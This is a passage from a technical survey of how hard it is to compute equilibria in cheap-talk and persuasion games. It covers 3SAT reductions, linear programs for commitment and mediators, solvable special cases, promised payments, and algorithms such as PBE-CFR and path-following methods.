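With commitment, the sender can simply recommend actions. Let q(a | ω) be the probability of recommending action a in state ω. The sender chooses these probabilities to maximise Σ_ω Σ_a μ(ω) q(a | ω) u_S(ω, a), subject to the obedience condition that the receiver never gains by deviating from the recommendation. The objective and the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program and can be solved in polynomial time. The example has 14 × 480 = 6,720 unknowns, a manageable number.

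The same example also shows what commitment changes. Clause A excludes only one assignment, so there are two opposite assignments that both satisfy it, such as (true, false, false) and (false, true, true). A committed sender can pool A with x₁A, ¬x₂A and ¬x₃A half the time and with ¬x₁A, x₂A and x₃A the other half. If the sender does the same for B, every variable state goes into a clause pool half the time and into its variable pool otherwise. The sender's expected payoff is then 12 × 1/2 × 1/14 = 3/7.

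This works for every formula that the reduction covers, satisfiable or not, and no rule gives the sender more. Each clause state uses up as much probability as three of its clause's six variable states have, and leaving it out would reduce the sender's payoff by more than those three could add. A committed sender can therefore get 3/7 without solving the formula. Without commitment, a sender in state x₁A would always choose the variable pool, worth 1, over the clause pool, worth 0. This rules out half-and-half arrangements, so the sender can get 3/7 only if the formula is satisfiable. In these games, deciding whether commitment has any value is the same problem as 3SAT.

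Babichenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of two features of cheap talk, either of which they say linear programming could handle alone. First, the sender must use only messages that are optimal in the current state. Second, the sender cannot deviate to a new posterior, because the receiver would not interpret an unfamiliar message as intended.

Linear programming also works with a mediator, because the honesty condition for a communication equilibrium is linear in the mediator's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the best communication equilibrium takes polynomial time even in games with many moves, whereas the same task is NP-hard for several kinds of correlated equilibrium. A computer can therefore quickly find the sender's best payoffs with commitment and with a mediator, both of which are upper limits on the sender's best PBE payoff.

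Some persuasion problems stay hard even when the sender can commit. The linear program is small only if there are few enough states to list. In a model by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu, the payoff from each action depends on a separate random draw, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions. Finding the best rule is then at least as hard as any problem in NP, even with one receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) studies several receivers who move in turn and must decide whether to follow the sender's recommendations before seeing them. The paper gives a polynomial-time method for two receivers and proves that the problem is NP-hard for three or more.

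### What this means for predictions

Economists can't expect a simple formula for the sender's best payoff in every cheap-talk game, because it would have to be complicated enough to encode NP-hard problems. Babichenko and colleagues contrast this with the simpler formulas for two other settings, the concave envelope for senders with commitment and the quasi-concave envelope for senders who don't care about the state. They suggest that this difference may help explain why economists became so interested in Bayesian persuasion after 2011. This is at most a partial explanation, since most economic models are small or have a special structure that makes them solvable by hand.

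NP-hardness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, no fast method works for every game, but hard games could be common or rare. The reduction needs many states, many actions and a sender whose payoff depends on the state, and fast methods exist for some games that lack one of these. In Crawford and Sobel's uniform-quadratic example, a formula gives every equilibrium. Kamenica and Lin's result on commitment provides another shortcut. When the committed sender doesn't need to randomise, the linear program almost always gives the best cheap-talk payoff too, so we don't need to search for equilibria. With many states, however, such games become rare as the number of actions grows.

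The result challenges the common assumption in economics that players will use the sender's best equilibrium. In a large game without a helpful structure, someone would have to find that equilibrium first. Learning from experience does not avoid this problem, because if a learning process always led quickly to the best equilibrium, a computer could simulate it and so solve every problem in NP quickly. The result does not undermine PBE as a description of stable behaviour, since players who have settled into an equilibrium do not need to search for one and each only has to respond well to the other.

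Learning algorithms can still find good equilibria in some games. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tested four standard learning algorithms on games with two states, two messages and two actions. In most of the games with a strict PBE, where each player would lose by making any other choice, the algorithms reliably reached one. When the only PBE required random choices, three of the four algorithms failed and the fourth succeeded only from some starting points. The sender's best equilibrium in the game with four actions also requires random choices. In the games built from formulas, the good equilibria are never strict, because at every pool the receiver is indifferent between the pool's action and the side bets.

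## 2022 to 2026: solvable cases and algorithms for larger games

The games in the hardness proof have many states, many actions and a sender whose payoff depends on the state. A computer can find the sender's best equilibrium quickly if the number of states is fixed, if the receiver has only two actions, or if the sender wants the same thing in every state.

### A fixed number of states

When the number of states is fixed, Babichenko and colleagues use their result that n states never require more than n messages. The sender then has only nⁿ plans, each assigning one message to every state, and the receiver has mⁿ plans, each assigning one of m actions to every message. The cheap-talk game becomes an ordinary two-player game in which each player picks one plan or randomizes over several.

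A computer can search for equilibria by guessing which plans each player uses with positive probability. The remaining conditions are linear, because the plans in use must be equally good and no other plan may be better. The computer solves for the probabilities, records the highest payoff for the sender, and tries the next guess. The players can reach any pair of equilibrium payoffs by mixing at most nⁿ plans each, so the number of guesses is polynomial in m when n is fixed.

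In the earlier example with two states and four actions, the sender has 4 plans and the receiver has 16. The sender can use any of 15 sets of plans, and the receiver can use any of 2,516 sets of up to four plans. A computer can check the resulting 37,740 combinations in moments, but the number of combinations grows roughly as the eighth power of m with two states and as the 81st power with three. The problem is therefore polynomial for a fixed number of states, but the search is impractical for much more than two.

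### Two actions

The method for two actions is much faster, and a person can often carry it out by hand. Because there are only two actions, a sender who prefers one of them in the current state uses the message that makes the receiver most likely to choose it. Two messages are therefore enough, each in effect recommending one action. If the sender is indifferent in some state, the message can recommend whichever action the receiver prefers there.

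As in Geffner's result for two actions, the sender's best equilibrium is either the one in which the receiver follows both recommendations or babbling. To determine which, Babichenko and colleagues' algorithm groups the states by which action the sender prefers and adds up the receiver's gain from action 1 over each group. For the receiver to follow both recommendations, the sum must be at least zero where the sender recommends action 1 and at most zero where the sender recommends action 2. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of states.

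The table applies the rule to the two sellers from the beginning, with 40 per cent good products. Action 1 is buying.

| Step | Seller who earns on any sale | Seller who loses on a bad sale |
|---|---|---|
| Products that the seller recommends | Good and bad | Good |
| Buyer's gain from buying those | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Buyer's gain from buying the rest | 0 | −0.6 |
| Does the buyer follow the advice? | No | Yes |
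| Seller's best equilibrium payoff | 0 | 0.4 |

The argument fails with three actions because a response to a message is then a pair of probabilities instead of a single number. Senders in different states can disagree about the best message even if they have the same favourite action. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Babichenko and colleagues said it was open whether a polynomial-time method exists for any fixed number of actions above two, even for three.

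### A sender who wants the same thing in every state

When the sender's payoff depends only on the action, Lipnowski and Ravid's condition on splits of the prior makes the problem manageable. Babichenko and colleagues credit earlier researchers with turning that condition into a fast algorithm.

One way to find the sender's best equilibrium payoff is to try each of the sender's possible payoffs in turn. For each payoff s, the algorithm discards every action worth less than s to the sender, then uses a linear program to check whether a committed sender could recommend only the remaining actions and have the receiver obey. The highest s that passes is the best equilibrium payoff. With m actions, this requires at most m linear programs.

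In the think-tank example, s = 2 leaves only the second reform, which the lawmaker would not always pass. With s = 1, both reforms remain and honest recommendations work, so the best payoff is 1.

### Promised payments

Geffner mainly studies games in which players can promise payments before nature draws the state. A promise may depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which everybody can verify afterwards. The money can go to the other player, like a refund or a tip, or to a third party. Economists call paying a third party "burning money" because neither player gets it. The promises are binding, but the sender can still send any message and the receiver can take any action.

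The seller who earns on any sale sells nothing when 40 per cent of products are good. If this seller promises to pay the buyer 0.2 on every purchase, the buyer's expected payoff from always buying rises from −0.2 to 0. The buyer breaks the tie in the seller's favour and buys every time, so the seller earns 0.8.

More generally, a sender who promises payments can guarantee the highest total payoff the two players can get when the receiver always takes the same action, minus the receiver's payoff from babbling. This holds even in the worst equilibrium that could follow the promise. A receiver who promises payments can't guarantee more than the babbling payoff, because babbling remains an equilibrium after any promise.

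#### Finding the best promise

A different problem is to find the promise that gives a player the highest payoff if the best equilibrium follows. When there are two actions, Geffner's algorithm finds the receiver's best promise in time proportional to the number of states.

The receiver can consider the states one at a time. In Geffner's example, a customer asks a technician whether to repair or replace an appliance. Suppose that when a repair would work, it is worth 3 more to the customer than a replacement, but the technician earns 1 more from a replacement. A tip of 1 for a successful repair makes the technician willing to recommend it, and the customer still gains 2. If the technician earned 4 more from a replacement, the necessary tip would exceed the customer's gain from the repair. The customer makes this comparison for every state in which the two disagree, then checks that the result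 is better than babbling.

The same problem is NP-hard for the sender, even with two actions. Suppose 40 per cent of a seller's products are good, and a good one is worth 1 to the buyer and earns the seller 1. Three kinds of bad product make up 20 per cent each.

| Kind of bad product | Buyer's loss from a purchase | Seller's earnings from a sale | Buyer's loss × 0.2 | Seller's earnings × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
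| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Without promises, the seller would recommend everything and the buyer would refuse. The seller can promise to burn 2 after selling a certain kind of bad product, and will then stop recommending that kind. The buyer's expected gain from good products is 0.4, so the buyer follows the advice as long as the total expected loss from the bad products the seller still recommends is at most 0.4.

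Recommending A alone uses 0.3 of this allowance and brings the seller's expected payoff to 0.6. Recommending B and C uses all of it and brings the payoff to 0.64, the highest that a fixed promise can achieve. Compensating the buyer for further bad sales would cost more than the sales bring in. With many kinds of product, choosing which to recommend becomes a knapsack problem (choosing which whole items to fit into a limited space), which is NP-hard. A small change in a promised payment can switch the seller's recommendation for a whole state, which abruptly changes the buyer's incentives. Geffner attributes the difficulty to these abrupt changes.

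#### Private lotteries

The difficulty disappears if the seller can commit to a lottery over promises and only the seller sees the result. In the example, the seller always promises to burn money after selling C, never promises to after selling A, and flips a fair coin to choose whether to promise it after selling B. The buyer knows the odds but not how the coin landed. The seller then recommends A always and B half the time, which uses the whole allowance of 0.4 and gives an expected payoff of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.66.

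The knapsack problem is easy when products can be split. The seller ranks the bad products by earnings per unit of the buyer's loss and includes them in that order until the allowance runs out, splitting the last one if necessary. Geffner's algorithm for two actions takes about n log n steps, as sorting does. He also proves that the sender never needs more than two promises, which differ in only one state, so a fixed promise can come close to the best lottery when no single state matters much.

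The lotteries can replace the commitment that cheap talk lacks. In the original example with one kind of bad product, a seller who earns on any sale would get 0.8 by committing to recommend every good product and two-thirds of the bad ones. Suppose instead that this seller enters a lottery that, with probability 1/3, requires the seller to burn 1.5 after selling a bad product. Selling a bad product would then yield −0.5, so a seller under this requirement doesn't recommend bad products, while a seller without it recommends everything. The buyer therefore hears the same recommendations as under commitment, and the seller never has to burn money.

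Geffner shows that this works for any finite number of actions. If players can only burn money, the sender's best payoff with private lotteries equals the payoff from Bayesian persuasion. If they can also pay each other, it equals the best payoff from persuasion combined with payments to the receiver for following recommendations. Linear programming finds both payoffs in polynomial time. The result requires a court or other authority that can verify the state and enforce a contract the receiver hasn't seen.

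Promises by both players can lower their total payoff. In one of Geffner's examples, the total is 6 in every equilibrium without promises. If both players make promises at the same time, there is also an equilibrium with a total of 5, even though neither player burns any money in it. The sender promises to burn 5 and the receiver 12 if the receiver takes a certain action in one state, and together these promises make the receiver take a less valuable action there. If the receiver promises first and the sender responds, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total. A computer can find it in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, but the players may end up in an equilibrium with a lower total.

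### Finding every sequential equilibrium

In larger games, with several moves and several players who have private information, an algorithm also has to handle beliefs off the equilibrium path. A computer can't try every sequence of small mistakes, so an algorithm that finds sequential equilibria needs a test that doesn't require checking those sequences.

*Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) gives such a test as polynomial equations and inequalities. It builds on results by Ebbe Hendon and co-authors and by Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny.

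The conditions for optimal choices are fairly simple. If beliefs are consistent, a player who can't gain by changing the choice at any single information set can't gain by changing several at once. Let β(a) be the probability of action a at an information set, U(a) the player's expected payoff from it given the player's belief, and U the expected payoff from the current strategy. The choice is optimal if, for every available action,

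U(a) ≤ U and β(a) × (U − U(a)) = 0.

The second condition says that a player may use an action only if it is as good as the strategy as a whole.

The conditions for consistent beliefs come from ratios. Suppose that two incumbents both notice that a firm has entered their market, and neither can see whether it used way A or way B. With small mistakes, each incumbent's belief in A divided by their belief in B equals β(A)/β(B). If μ₂ and μ₃ are the two incumbents' beliefs, it follows that

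μ₂(A) × μ₃(B) = μ₂(B) × μ₃(A).

This equation still makes sense when the probability of a mistake reaches zero, and it implies that the incumbents must agree. Kohlberg and Reny showed that a finite list of such equations characterises consistency in any finite game.

Finding all the equations takes a lot of computation. Graf and colleagues' method may have to examine up to 3^M geometric shapes called cones, where M is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of positions that share an information set. The entry game from the beginning has five actions and one such pair, so M is 6 and there are at most 729 cones. With 30 actions and ten pairs, the limit is about 12 quintillion, although the method can skip some of them. Testing a single proposed assessment is easier, because only one of these cones is relevant.

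The computer then solves the equations using cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm whose running time is doubly exponential in the number of unknown probabilities. If it took 2 to the power 2ᵏ steps for k unknowns, going from four unknowns to five would raise the number of steps from about 65,000 to about 4 billion.

The method finds every sequential equilibrium exactly, including infinite families. In one of Graf and colleagues' examples, player 1 gets 0 whatever happens and so may choose action a with any probability. The output gives three families of equilibria, for probabilities below, at and above 2/3, with player 2's response in each. The program can also solve a whole class of games at once by leaving some payoffs as unspecified parameters. It handles small signalling games, but Graf and colleagues say it is infeasible for large ones. They suggest it could help in teaching.

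### Following a path to one equilibrium

A computer can find one sequential equilibrium without listing them all. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, start from an artificial game with an obvious solution and gradually turn it into the real game.

A number t measures how artificial the game is. At t = 1, each player's payoff depends only on how close they stay to a given strategy that uses every action, so that strategy is the solution. As t falls towards 0, the real payoffs get more weight. While t is positive, every action keeps a positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. The computer follows the solution in small steps, correcting it after each one. The limit as t approaches 0 is a sequential equilibrium, because the solutions along the path form the sequence of strategies with mistakes that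 the definition requires.

Theodore Turocy had already proposed a method of this type, which is available in the software package Gambit. In one game, the only sequential equilibrium uses a certain action with probability 2/7, or about 0.285714. Gambit gave 0.284830 for this probability, and Cao and Dang's method gave 0.285710.

They also tested two versions of the method on ten randomly generated games of each size. The table gives running times for the faster version on a computer with two server processors.

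| Players | Information sets | Actions at each | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 or 10 | 36 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2 or 25 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 7 | 16 | 2, 3 or 5 | 37 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

These games are too large to solve by hand, but they are still small. Running times varied a lot between games of the same size. Following such a path to its end is PSPACE-complete in the worst case. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP, so a fast general method is unlikely. The path also leads to only one equilibrium, which may not be good for any of the players.

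### Minimising regret at every information set

Bonanno's version of PBE is easier to compute with because it replaces sequences of mistakes with a ranking of how plausible each history is. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, introduced PBE-CFR, an algorithm for computing it in two-player games.

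In counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that Martin Zinkevich and co-authors published in 2007, a program plays the game against itself many times. At each information set, it tracks its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned on average by always taking that action there. It then favours the actions with the highest regret. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

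Ordinary CFR gives little weight to regret at an information set that the other player rarely allows play to reach, and none if play never reaches it. This makes sense for Nash equilibrium but can leave an empty threat in the solution. PBE-CFR calculates regret as though play had reached the information set, using the player's belief about what has happened.

In the first round of the entry game, the program makes every action equally likely, and player 2 believes that ways A and B are equally likely after an entry. Fighting then gives her −1 and accommodating gives her 0.5. Her current strategy gives −0.25, so her regret is −0.75 for fighting and 0.75 for accommodating. Player 1 expects 0 from staying out, 1 from way A and 0.5 from way B, for an average of 0.5, so way A is the only action with positive regret. In the next round, player 1 enters by way A and player 2 accommodates. The program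 updates player 2's belief, so she is now certain that an entry was by way A, and neither player has a reason to change. As the rounds continue, the average strategy approaches the game's only PBE.

#### Updating beliefs

After each round, the program builds Bonanno's plausibility ranking from the current strategies. If play can reach an information set, the program uses Bayes' rule there. Otherwise, it gives equal probability to the most plausible histories and zero to the rest.

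The rule selects one of the many beliefs that Bonanno's definition allows. In the beer-quiche game, suppose both types of sender choose quiche and the receiver unexpectedly sees beer. Nature's choice of a strong or weak sender does not affect plausibility, so the two types are equally plausible and the rule gives each probability one half, even though nine in ten senders are strong. With this belief, the receiver is indifferent between dueling and not dueling. An equilibrium that depends on a different off-path belief could still be a PBE, but this rule would not produce that belief.

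#### What the guarantee covers

Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges to a PBE in two-player zero-sum games. The largest possible remaining regret at an information set shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The time per round grows in proportion to the number of positions and the square of the largest number of actions.

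This guarantee does not help with cheap talk. In a zero-sum game between a sender and a receiver, the receiver can secure the babbling payoff by ignoring the message, and the sender can hold the receiver to that payoff by babbling. Messages therefore can't change either player's expected payoff in equilibrium. Communication is useful only when the players' interests partly coincide, and the proof does not cover those games.

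The starting point can also be an obstacle in cheap talk. If every message is initially equally likely in every state, the players begin by babbling, and the sender has no regret about any message. An algorithm that treats actions with equal regret alike will then keep choosing messages at random and never leave babbling. The learning programs in Condorelli and Furlan's experiment avoided this because their random exploration made some messages slightly informative.

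#### Measured performance

For games that are not zero-sum, Konicki and colleagues relied on experiments with about 2,000 test games, which they generated from two versions of a card game. In each round, nature draws an event that neither player sees, player 1 acts, and player 2 sees this action and responds. For each solution, they calculated the most a player could gain by changing a single choice at any information set. The table gives averages of this gain for games with payoffs of around 10.

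| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Largest gain from one change, smaller version | Largest gain from one change, larger version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The solutions are very close to a PBE, since a player could gain only about a thousandth of a typical payoff by deviating. But ten times as many rounds reduced these gains by only 30 per cent in the smaller version and 15 per cent in the larger one. If the gains were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, they would have fallen by 68 per cent. They may be levelling off above zero, and no theorem rules this out for such games.

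PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but its running times were of the same order of magnitude. The extra time is modest given that the algorithm produces sensible behaviour off the equilibrium path.

Konicki and colleagues also tested whether PBE helps researchers study games too large to write down. They used a program that builds a simplified model of the game from simulations, solves it, and uses the solution to decide which strategies to add to the model. In a version of the card game, models that used PBE mostly approached an equilibrium of the full game faster than models that used Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game where players could truthfully disclose whether they had a good outside offer, neither was clearly better. They suggest this is because the bargaining game's models contained few information sets with more than one position, and beliefs matter only at those.

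### Why a mediator makes the best equilibrium easier to find

PBE-CFR and the path-following methods are designed to find an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) proved that when a game has a mediator, an algorithm can find the best equilibrium in polynomial time, even with many players. "Best" can be defined by any measure, such as one player's payoff or the sum of all payoffs.

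The mediator is treated as an extra player. Whenever another player has to move, that player reports to the mediator, receives a recommendation and then chooses an action. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider equilibria in which players report honestly to the mediator and follow its recommendations.

Including every possible conversation would make this enlarged game enormous, so Zhang and Sandholm remove most of them. Equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so they leave out every case in which two or more players deviate. They also replace with silence any lie that the mediator could detect immediately, such as a report that contradicts the player's earlier ones. A position in the enlarged game then consists of a position in the original game and, if a player has deviated, the false story that player has told so far.

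The size of the enlarged game is roughly only the product of the number of positions in the original game and the number of possible stories its players have between them. With 10,000 positions and 1,000 stories, the enlarged game has about 10 million positions. Everyone except the possible deviator follows a known strategy, so a standard reformulation of the deviator's problem makes the conditions for honesty and obedience linear in the mediator's probabilities. The result is a linear program like the one for a single sender and receiver.

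The mediator's memory is essential. In a correlated equilibrium of a game with many moves, the mediator also recommends actions but can't use what one player has said when advising another. Finding the best such equilibrium is NP-hard. A mediator who forgets must give the same recommendations in situations it can't tell apart, even though its earlier recommendations affect how likely those situations are, so linear constraints can no longer describe its strategies. Zhang and Sandholm argue that communication equilibrium is also more realistic in many applications, since a ride-sharing company, for example, has no reason to forget what its drivers have told it.

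The amount of computation needed depends heavily on whether players can lie. If they can stay silent but not lie, there are no false reports to account for, and the size of the linear program is almost proportional to that of the original game. With 10,000 positions, at most four choices at each and at most ten moves in a row, the enlarged game has no more than 400,000 positions. Zhang and Sandholm tested their method on versions of Battleship and other standard games, using four processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. The case without lies scaled far better than the general one, and some computations ran out of memory.

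The method uses a weaker equilibrium concept than PBE, requiring only that honesty and obedience form a Nash equilibrium of the game with the mediator. The mediator may therefore threaten a deviator with recommendations that other players would not want to follow if they knew about the deviation. The weaker concept makes no difference with one sender and one receiver. In longer games, the result is still an upper limit on what any PBE can achieve, but players who act optimally after every unexpected move may be unable to reach it.
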